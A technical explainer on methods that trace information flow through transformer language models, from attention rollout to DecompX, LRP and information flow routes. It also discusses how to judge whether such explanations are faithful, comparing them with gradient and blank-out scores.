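# Evaluating the faithfulness of information-flow explanations of transformers

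## What is an information-flow explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each input token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers), revises these vectors layer by layer, then computes an output from them, such as a probability for every possible next token. An information-flow explanation is an estimate of how much each input token contributes to the later vectors or to the output, based on the model's internal computation. Developers use these estimates to find which words a prediction depends on, and sometimes to trace the path that information from those words took to the output.

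After "the key to the cabinets", the next verb should be "is", not "are", because the subject is "key", even though the plural noun "cabinets" is closer to the verb. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer on sentences like this, and it correctly predicted whether the missing verb was singular or plural 96 percent of the time. They chose the task because grammar gives a clear hypothesis about which word the model needs.

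### One transformer layer

The equations here follow *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) and describe an encoder such as BERT, a model in which every position can draw on every other. A placeholder token stands at the gap where the verb belongs. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ when it enters the layer. Three learned matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value (the key vector has nothing to do with the word "key"):

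$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights determine how much of each value vector goes into a sum at position $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and value vectors differ in length, so a token that receives half of the attention adds almost nothing if its value vector is very short. A heat map of attention weights looks like an explanation largely because the weights look like percentages, but it leaves out these lengths.

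A token can affect an attention step in two ways. Through the value path, its content enters another position via its value vector. Through the attention-pattern effect, it changes the queries and keys, and so changes where the model attends, without copying its content.

Each layer runs several of these attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The base version of BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The layer joins the outputs of the heads, multiplies them by a further matrix $W_O$, adds the original vector $x_i$ back in (the residual connection) and rescales the result (layer normalisation, LN):

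$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{concat}(a_i^1, \dots, a_i^H)\, W_O + x_i\big)$$

Because of the residual connection, a position keeps a share of its earlier content whatever the heads bring in. Last comes the feed-forward network, two matrices with a simple nonlinearity between them, again with a residual connection and a normalisation:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\max(0,\; u_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2 + u_i\big)$$

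The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens, although it holds most of an encoder's parameters and can amplify or cancel what attention has added. Context mixing is the entry of information from other tokens into a token's representation at a layer. It happens in the attention step, but how much it affects the layer's output depends on every component.

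Decoder language models, which generate text from left to right, have the same parts with some changes. A causal mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones, and many decoders normalise before each step instead of after it. Decoders also have no placeholder at the gap, so the model has to predict the verb from the vector at "cabinets", the last word.

### Why late attention weights do not refer to words

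In the first layer a weight on position $j$ is a weight on the word at position $j$, since nothing else has entered that vector yet. From the second layer on this no longer holds. Pretend for a moment that layers mix content in fixed proportions, and that after layer 1 the vector at "cabinets" is 60 percent "cabinets" and 40 percent "key". In layer 2 the gap puts a weight of 0.9 on the "cabinets" position and 0.1 on itself. A heat map of layer 2 would point to "cabinets" almost exclusively, yet 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of what the gap received came from "key". (The numbers are invented, and real layers do not mix in fixed proportions, which is why the problem is hard.)

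Trained models show the effect. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, even for sentences that the model classified correctly. The mixing is only partial, however. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to measure how much of a position's vector comes from its own input token, and found that this share falls steadily with depth but usually remains the largest single contribution. It can still be well under half of the total. An attention weight in a late layer is therefore weak evidence about the word at the attended position, and how weak depends on the layer and the model.

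Flow methods arose from a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention step on top. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out, and very different weights often gave the same prediction. In one hostile film review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" while the model's score stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights had been chosen separately for each example, without the parameters that normally compute them, so the search had not produced a working model that attends in the alternative way. They also argued that attention could be one valid explanation among several. They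 then trained whole models that reached the same predictions with different attention, though with less extreme weights. A simpler network performed poorly when given those weights, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 for the original weights and 0.863 for equal ones. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The dispute remains unsettled. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites both papers before treating attention over sentences as a partial explanation.

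One comparison in Jain and Wallace's data suggests that mixing caused much of the disagreement between attention and gradients. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other with a recurrent encoder, which blends each word with its neighbours. With an encoder that kept the word vectors separate, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, concluded that people who want to know which input words matter should use methods that cover the whole computation from input to output, such as gradients, instead of attention. Flow methods keep the internal quantities and trace the mixing back to the input. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

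The underlying warning still applies. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to that word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it did not, so the attention weights did not distinguish failures from successes.

### Three kinds of claim

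A flow explanation usually arrives as a set of scores or a heat map, and readers can take it to assert quite different things.

A single-layer claim describes how one layer mixes its inputs. In the example, such a claim might be that in layer 2, the vector at "cabinets" contributed more to the gap than the vector at "key" did. This claim is about vectors at positions, so it can be true even if the word "cabinets" has little influence on the verb.

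A token-contribution claim relates input tokens directly to the end result, without describing the layers in between. For example, it might say that "key" contributed more than "cabinets" to the model's preference for "is". Such a claim must specify what the tokens contribute to. The word "cabinets" may contribute a lot to the final vector at the gap but negatively to the score for "is", because what it adds pushes the model towards "are".

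A route claim gives the path that information took. For example, the singular number of "key" went to the "cabinets" position in layer 1 and from there to the gap in layer 2. In the invented numbers above, 0.36 of the content arrived by this route. Another model might take 0.36 directly from "key", and a method that reports only token contributions would give the two models the same score for that word. A full route claim must also specify whether the word acted through the value path or through the attention-pattern effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* bases its method on this difference. Deleting a token from a layer's input changes queries and keys as well as values, which changes the attention weights under study. The method therefore sets only the value vectors to zero and leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged.

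Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. The same paper compares methods on single layers and on whole models in separate experiments. For the single-layer comparison, it removes the step that two earlier methods use to combine their layers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". An explanation that highlights "key" is plausible, because the verb should agree with "key", but it is unfaithful if "cabinets" caused the error. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but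 unfaithful explanation of that prediction may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Human labels of the important words cannot measure it either, since they record how the task should be done, and an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers.

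Using real quantities from inside the model doesn't make a flow explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that any method is inherently interpretable, and they cite attention as one that researchers had accepted too readily.

### Why a test needs a stand-in

Faithfulness is hard to check in a transformer, even though every weight and activation can be inspected, because the computation does not specify how much of the output is due to each token. The softmax, the normalisations and the feed-forward network all combine their inputs in ways that cannot be split into one part per token without some further convention. For example, suppose an output is 1 if two words both appear and 0 otherwise. When both appear, deleting either word lowers the output by 1, so by deletion each word contributes 1 and the contributions add up to twice the output. Dividing the output equally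 instead gives each word 0.5. Both answers are based on complete knowledge of the system and differ only in the convention they use.

Researchers therefore test for some consequence that a faithful explanation should have, and each such test relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly when similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They did not endorse all of these, and the two-word example already violates the independence assumption. The assumption about identical predictions also fails for claims about routes, because two models can agree on every input and still move information differently. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect each method to fail somewhere,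 and they ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and regions of input rather than a single yes or no.

An explanation has to make a definite claim before it can be tested. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that scores and highlighted words do not by themselves specify a claim. Highlighting "key" could mean that the preference for "is" would weaken without it, or that "key" alone would be enough to produce the preference. Standard measures for these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

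Five kinds of test are in use for flow explanations:

- Agreement tests compare the token scores with blank-out scores (the fall in the correct answer's probability when an uninformative token replaces a word) or with gradient attribution (a score from the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding, its initial vector).
- Perturbation tests remove tokens in the order that the explanation gives and plot the model's output against the share removed.
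- Cue-word tests use sentences in which one word alone determines the correct answer, as "key" does for "is", and check whether the explanation ranks that word highly.
- Ground-truth tests apply the method to a model whose internal flow the researchers already know, either because they built it or because they established the flow independently.
- Intervention tests change an activation or connection inside the model, often by patching in its value from another input, and measure whether the output responds as the proposed route implies.

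## How do the main methods compute flow, and what does each assume?

The methods that compute the scores for these tests differ greatly in how much of the transformer they cover. The oldest, from 2020, use little more than attention weights. Later ones add the value vectors, the measured effect of the residual connections, the normalisations and finally the feed-forward network. Each addition removes an assumption but usually requires a new one. The later methods designed for decoder language models divide up the score of a particular next word.

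A toy model with two layers and three tokens, a, b and c, is enough to show where the methods differ in calculating how much each token contributes to the final vector at c. In both layers, a and b attend only to themselves, while c attends to a with weight 0.8, to b with weight 0.2, and not to itself.

### Attention weights as shares or as capacities

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, starts from the residual connection. Suppose that attention mixes vectors in exact proportion to its weights, with no value matrix or anything else in between. A layer then turns the stack of vectors $V$ into $AV + V = (A + I)V$. Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again, and multiplying the layers together gives the rollout $R$:

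$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\, \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ holds the estimated share of each input token in the final vector at position $i$. The matrix product computes each share by multiplying the weights along every path from position $i$ down to that token and adding up the results.

In the toy model, the row of $\hat{A}$ for c is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Two paths lead from the final vector at c down to a. One moves to a in layer 2 and stays there (0.4 × 1 = 0.4). The other stays at c in layer 2 and moves to a in layer 1 (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Adding the two paths gives 0.60 for a, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for b and 0.25 for c.

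These shares are correct only if each attention weight equals the proportion of content that moves, every head matters equally, the residual connection supplies exactly half of each new vector, and the feed-forward network does not change the proportions. Abnar and Zuidema deliberately kept the method simple so that it would need only attention weights, and they advised caution in interpreting the results.

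Attention flow uses the same averaged matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, and requires that whatever enters an intermediate vector also leaves it. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that could pass between the final vector at c and one input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so each of the two paths to a carries 0.4. They share no pipe, so together they carry 0.8. Token b gets 0.2 and c gets 0.5.

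These three numbers add up to 1.5 because the algorithm computes each maximum separately, as if the other tokens used none of the capacity. They are upper limits rather than shares. In practice, attention flow spreads its scores over the group of most attended tokens, while rollout gives sharper differences. Attention flow also requires far more computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the amount grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

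Both methods need a correction before use on a decoder. Under a causal mask, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so early tokens collect more flow regardless of their content. For example, suppose a decoder has three tokens, and each attends equally to every position the mask allows. After two layers of rollout, the last position gives 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although it weighted them equally in both layers. With enough layers, nearly all the weight would end up on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with an encoder, recommend first normalising for the positions open to attention.

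### Measuring the vectors that attention adds

Rollout and attention flow both ignore the lengths of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ as a single vector and used its Euclidean length as the score:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Suppose the transformed vectors $f$ of a and b in the toy model have lengths 0.1 and 2. In one layer, a then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and b contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. This ranks b above a, the reverse of their order under rollout and attention flow.

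BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, behaves like token a. It receives large attention weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that its transformed vectors tend to be short where those weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds little. A head that puts most of its weight there is probably doing close to nothing in that position. For most other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency (0.06).

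The 2020 score covers attention alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended it to the attention block, which consists of attention, the residual connection and the first normalisation. The residual connection is easy to include, since it adds $x_i$ as a separate term. The normalisation is harder. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each dimension by a learned factor $\gamma$. Subtracting the mean can be done part by part. For the division, the method uses the standard deviation of the complete sum for every part:

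$$u_i = \sum_j T_{ij} + \beta, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m(z_{ij})}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what token $j$ adds at position $i$, summed over the heads, plus $x_i$ itself when $j = i$. The vector $y_i$ is the sum of these parts, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\beta$ is a learned constant. The score is the length of $T_{ij}$.

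The parts of this split add up exactly to the block's true output. However, $T_{ij}$ is not necessarily the amount that would disappear without token $j$, because the standard deviation and the attention weights depend on all the tokens, and the method keeps both at the values they had with every token present.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the split into per-token parts to the end of the encoder layer. The feed-forward network's nonlinearity rules out an exact split of this kind, so GlobEnc leaves out the network's direct effect on each token's part but keeps the second residual connection and the second normalisation. The network still has an indirect influence, because its output affects the standard deviation in that normalisation. GlobEnc then multiplies the matrices of vector lengths across layers as rollout does, but without mixing in the identity matrix,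 since the scores already include the residual connections.

Covering more of the layer does not always improve the scores. When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first normalisation, the combined scores agreed much less with gradients than when they included both or neither. A method that stops partway through a layer may capture a distortion that the next component would have cancelled.

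### Accounting for direction

Length says nothing about whether a token's part points the same way as the result. ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) addresses this. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the 2021 split of the attention block but scored each part by its distance from the block's output:

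$$d_{ij} = \|u_i - T_{ij}\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; \|u_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|u_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The subscript 1 stands for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all dimensions. A part gets a high score if it is close to the output, and zero if it is farther away than the output's own length. The scores at each position add up to one, and ALTI multiplies the matrices of these scores across layers.

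Ferrando and colleagues abandoned Euclidean length for two reasons. First, the final vectors in a trained model all point in similar directions, while the parts that form them are much more spread out, so direction carries information. Second, a few dimensions have unusually large values, and these dominate Euclidean length because it squares every entry.

A one-dimensional version of the toy model shows what the change does. Without normalisation, if the residual connection at c supplies +1, a adds +0.08 and b adds −0.40, the output is 0.68. Measured by length, b contributes five times as much as a. ALTI gives raw scores of 0.36 to c and 0.08 to a, and sets b's negative score to zero. Normalising these scores gives final shares of 0.82 for c, 0.18 for a and zero for b.

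Like rollout, ALTI ranks a above b, but for a different reason. Its score of zero for b makes sense if the reader wants to know which tokens pushed the output in the direction it took, but not if they want to know how much each token changed it. Without b, the output would have been 1.08, so b changed it more than a did. An ALTI score of zero can therefore mean that a token opposed the result, which matters for any test that removes tokens and measures the change.

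Value Zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that removes only value vectors, measures such a change directly, inside one layer. It recomputes the layer's output at position $i$ with token $j$'s value vector set to zero in every head, then takes the cosine distance from the original output:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without $j$'s value vector. The method compares them at the end of the layer, so it includes the feed-forward network, with its actual nonlinearity, and both normalisations, without having to split or linearise anything. It requires recomputing the layer once for each token.

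Removing tokens one at a time is known to understate the importance of redundant tokens. If two tokens add the same vector and that vector dominates the output, removing either one barely changes the output's direction, so both score close to zero even though together they account for nearly all of the output. Cosine distance also ignores changes in length. This probably matters little in BERT, where every layer ends in a normalisation, but in a decoder that normalises before each step, a vector's length affects how far later additions can turn it.

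Value Zeroing alone supports only claims about single layers. To get scores for the whole model, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combines the layers by rollout, as GlobEnc and ALTI do. All three methods therefore replace rollout's attention weights with better scores but still assume that content moves through the layers in fixed, positive shares.

### Keeping vectors separate across layers

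Multiplying shares loses information because two routes can cancel. Suppose that the content of a reaches c along two routes and that one adds some vector while the other adds its exact opposite. The net contribution is zero, but rollout adds up two positive shares. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoided this by never reducing the vectors to single numbers between layers. Their method writes the vector at each position as a sum with one part per input token, and it sends every part through the next layer separately:

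$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

In the attention step, token $k$'s part at position $i$ is computed by summing $k$'s parts from all the positions that $i$ attends to, each multiplied by the attention weight and by the value and output matrices. The normalisations use the standard deviation of the complete vector, as in the 2021 split. For a text of 500 tokens, the method has to store 250,000 vectors per layer instead of 500.

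The feed-forward network needs an approximation. For every neuron, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin whose slope is the neuron's actual output divided by its actual input:

$$\theta = \frac{f_{\mathrm{act}}(x)}{x}, \qquad f_{\mathrm{act}}(x) = \theta x = \sum_k \theta\, x_{\Leftarrow k}$$

The line matches the output exactly at the observed input, so the parts still add up, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x). If token a contributes +3 and token b contributes −2, the input is 1, the slope is 1, and both tokens keep their parts. If a contributes +2 and b contributes −3, the input is −1, and the output and slope are both 0. Both tokens then score zero, even though the neuron would have output 2 without b.

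Bias vectors, the learned constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, don't belong to any token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part, so long, well-aligned parts receive more. Without the biases, the method would be simpler but the scores would no longer add up to the model's output. In Modarressi and colleagues' tests, the choice made little difference to the ranking of tokens, but it changed which scores were positive and which were negative.

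The last step is the classification head, the small network that turns the final vector into class scores. DecompX sends the parts through the head as well, so each token receives a positive or negative number for each class, and the numbers for a class sum to the model's score for it. GlobEnc and ALTI stop before the head, so swapping it for one that gave the opposite answer would not change their scores. Modarressi and colleagues developed and tested DecompX on English text classification with encoders, and they lacked the resources to evaluate it on larger language models such as GPT-2.

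### Dividing up the score of the next word

A decoder makes it easier to connect flow to the output. Its final vector is the initial embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added, and the score for a word $w$ (its logit, the raw number before the softmax) is the dot product of this vector with a learned vector $U_w$. The logit therefore splits into the same sum. ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, computes how much each position's vector adds to the logit in each layer. It then uses ALTI's shares to trace that amount back to the input tokens:

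$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_j \big(T_{tj}^{\ell} \cdot U_w\big)\, m_{js}^{\ell-1}$$

The term in brackets is what the vector at position $j$ adds to the logit in layer $\ell$ when the model predicts from position $t$, and $m_{js}$ is the share of input token $s$ in that vector. In their illustration, one position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting the scores for another output word gives a contrastive explanation, such as why the model gives "is" a higher logit than "are".

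ALTI-Logit can give a word's contribution the wrong sign, because the amount in brackets can be positive or negative but the shares are always positive. For example, if the vector at "cabinets" raises the preference for "is" by 1, and ALTI attributes 60 percent of this vector to "cabinets" and 40 percent to "key", then "cabinets" receives +0.6 even when its own content pushed towards "are" and the whole rise came from "key". ALTI-Logit also leaves the contributions of the feed-forward blocks as separate items, which count towards the logit but are not attributed to any word.

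Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the logit and works backwards. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules for transformers and compared them with ALTI-Logit. At each linear step, a neuron passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed:

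$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the input, $w_{ij}$ the weight on it and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 6, they receive relevance of 4 and 2. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged. Standard LRP treats the attention weights and the standard deviations in the normalisations as constants. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb.

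Under these rules, LRP and DecompX are closely related. Passing relevance back through a neuron unchanged and then dividing it in proportion to the neuron's inputs is equivalent to replacing the activation function with a line through the origin. Both methods also hold the same two quantities fixed. Apart from the effects of biases and the stabilising $\epsilon$, DecompX's forward pass and LRP's backward pass should therefore give each token the same score, so comparing them mostly tests how each handles biases. LRP needs much less computation because it does not require a separate vector for every pair of tokens. Arras and colleagues prove that multiplying an ordinary gradient by the input produces LRP scores, provided that the software treats the fixed quantities as constants.

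AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, drops the assumption that attention weights are constants. Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can also receive relevance for changing where the model attends. The equal split is a convention, but a natural one, because doubling either factor doubles the product. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give each factor the full relevance, counting it twice. Deletion has the same problem when an output requires two words. AttnLRP does multiply the gradient by the input for the softmax, and this step does not preserve the total relevance.

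Arras and colleagues also adapted ALTI-Logit to the Llama family of decoders and ran all three methods on Llama 3 models. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, because the position of BERT's normalisations would have required a substantial redesign.

### From token scores to a route

Rollout adds up paths, and the other methods for whole models also end with one number for each token, so their results don't show the route the information took. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) keeps the route. It treats a decoder as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position, before and after each block, and whose edges are the operations that connect them. The algorithm starts at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction. It scores every edge into that node with ALTI's distance formula, keeps those above a threshold $\tau$, and repeats this for the nodes at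 the other end of the kept edges until it reaches the input. Each attention head has its own edges, so the result shows which heads carried information from which positions.

The method needs only one run of the model per text and no second, contrasting input. Ferrando and Voita report that it takes 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, used the routes together with path patching, which replaces the signal along single connections. The study describes how the routes tend to contain more generic components and form larger circuits (sets of components that carry out a task).

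Part of the reason is that the algorithm compares each edge only with the other edges into the same node, so it keeps a strong edge into a barely relevant node. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. With the one-dimensional ALTI shares from the toy model (0.82 for c, 0.18 for a), a threshold of 0.04, which Ferrando and Voita used for one of their examples, keeps both edges, whereas 0.2 would remove a from the route. Feed-forward blocks tend to pass the threshold easily because the method leaves each one whole but divides attention into many small pieces.

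A less obvious limit is that the scores never use the vector $U_w$ of any word. The routes describe how the final vector was formed, so they would be the same for the predicted word and the second most likely word.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Rollout's assumption of an equal split between attention and the residual connection is the easiest to check, because researchers can measure the split. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) defined a mixing ratio, the length of what other tokens add to a position divided by that length plus the length of what the position keeps. Rollout's weights imply a ratio of 48.6 percent for BERT-base, but the measured average over the whole attention block was 18.8 percent. No other constant would be accurate either, since the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across tokens and layers and was higher in a very small BERT (37 percent) than in the large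 one (15 percent).

The error grows with depth. If a position kept half of its content in each of 12 layers, the share that never left would be 0.02 percent. At the measured average it would be about 8 percent, though this is only a rough guide because it applies the same average to every layer. The measurement relies on vector length, which has the weaknesses already described, but the gap between the assumed and measured values is too large for those weaknesses to explain.

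Researchers can also test an omission by putting the missing component back and seeing whether the scores change. In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues added the feed-forward network to GlobEnc and removed it from DecompX. They also compared separate vectors with rollout, keeping most other things equal. Each simplification made the explanations worse at predicting the effect of masking tokens. This shows that the omitted parts matter, but whether the explanations are worse overall depends on whether masking is a good test.

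Linear approximations predict what would happen without a token's part, and this can be checked by computing the real result, as with the neuron that b switched off. The assumption of fixed attention weights can be checked in a similar way, by changing a token, rerunning the model and measuring how far the weights move. Scores that add up to the output are not evidence for these approximations. DecompX guarantees the right total however large the errors in the individual parts are. For LRP, Arras and colleagues rightly recommend using the sum, with all biases set to zero, to check the software.

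Other choices are conventions that don't correspond to anything in the model. No measurement could show that a weight and a value vector should each get exactly half the credit for their product, or that a bias belongs to the tokens most aligned with it. The choice between Manhattan and Euclidean distance is similar, although the model's dimensions with unusually large values give a reason to prefer one. Researchers can judge these conventions only by their consequences, and their judgment will depend on which consequences they pick.

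It helps to check that two methods' scores refer to the same thing before comparing them in a test. In the table, "fixed" means the method keeps the attention weights at their observed values.

| Method | What it includes | Signed scores | Refers to an output class or word | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention weights; residual connection at a fixed half | No | No | Fixed |
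| Attention flow | Same as rollout, with weights as capacities | No | No | Fixed |
| Norm-based, 2020 | Attention weights and value vectors in one layer | No | No | Fixed |
| Norm-based, 2021 | Whole attention block in one layer | No | No | Fixed |
| GlobEnc | Encoder layer without the feed-forward network's direct effect; layers combined by rollout | No | No | Fixed |
| ALTI | Whole attention block, with direction; layers combined by rollout | No | No | Fixed |
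| Value Zeroing | Whole encoder layer; rollout for whole-model scores | No | No | Fixed within the layer |
| DecompX | All layers, biases and classification head | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
| ALTI-Logit | Attention blocks traced to tokens; feed-forward blocks counted separately | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
| LRP | All layers | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
| AttnLRP | All layers, including queries and keys | Yes | Yes | Not fixed |
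| Information flow routes | Each attention head, residual connections, feed-forward blocks left whole | No | No | Fixed |

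## Does agreement with ablations or gradients show that an explanation is faithful?

The oldest test of flow explanations compares their scores with scores for the same tokens obtained by blanking out tokens or computing gradients. Close agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because the second set of scores may be wrong and because two sets can agree just because their formulas are similar. Agreement with the measured effect of replacing a word is stronger evidence than agreement with gradients, but it supports only claims about how much tokens contribute, and only for the kind of replacement the researchers chose.

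### How the comparison works

For each sentence, researchers first compute a reference score for every token. Blank-out takes one extra run of the model per token, with a marker for unknown words in the token's place. Gradient attribution needs only one backward pass, which gives the derivatives for all the tokens at once. The researchers then take the flow scores for the position that makes the prediction. Since the two sets have different units, they compare only the order of the tokens, usually with Spearman's rank correlation:

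$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two lists. The formula assumes no ties. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Papers normally report an average over many sentences.

Rank correlation counts every rank equally, so the result can depend mostly on tokens that hardly matter. Suppose that blank-out ranks the words of "the key to the cabinets" in the order "key", "cabinets", "to", first "the", second "the". A flow method that swaps "key" and "cabinets" scores 0.9, although it ranks the wrong noun first. A method that gets both nouns right but swaps "to" with the second "the" scores only 0.6. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a real case in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. On one film review, almost all of their methods highlighted the word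 "technically", yet the average rank correlation between the methods was 0.01. Comparing only the top few tokens would help, but they point out that it is hard to choose how many for each model and task.

Special tokens can distort the result even more. Many encoders add a classification token at the start of the text, and a classifier reads its final vector. If two rankings agree perfectly on five words, but the flow method ranks this token first and blank-out ranks it last, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.14. The correlation is also noisy for short sentences. For unrelated rankings of $n$ tokens, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five tokens and 0.2 for 26.

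### Results on encoders, 2020 to 2023

Abnar and Zuidema used both references on 2,000 test sentences from their verb-number task. They also used gradients on 100 film-review sentences, which DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified as positive or negative. The table gives their average correlations, with rollout and attention flow taken at the last layer.

| Score | Blank-out, verb number | Gradients, verb number | Gradients, film reviews |
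|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods clearly improve on the last layer's attention weights. However, in this small model, rollout ranked the words almost no better than the first layer's weights, which still correspond to individual words. The results therefore support tracing late attention back to the input, but they don't show that rollout is more informative to a user than the first layer alone.

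On film reviews, the correlations are close to zero for every method. They varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is the spread expected from unrelated rankings of 26 tokens. With 100 sentences, the small differences between methods may be noise. One possible reason for the drop is that a single noun determines the verb's number, whereas several words can contribute to a review's tone, so their ranking is less clear.

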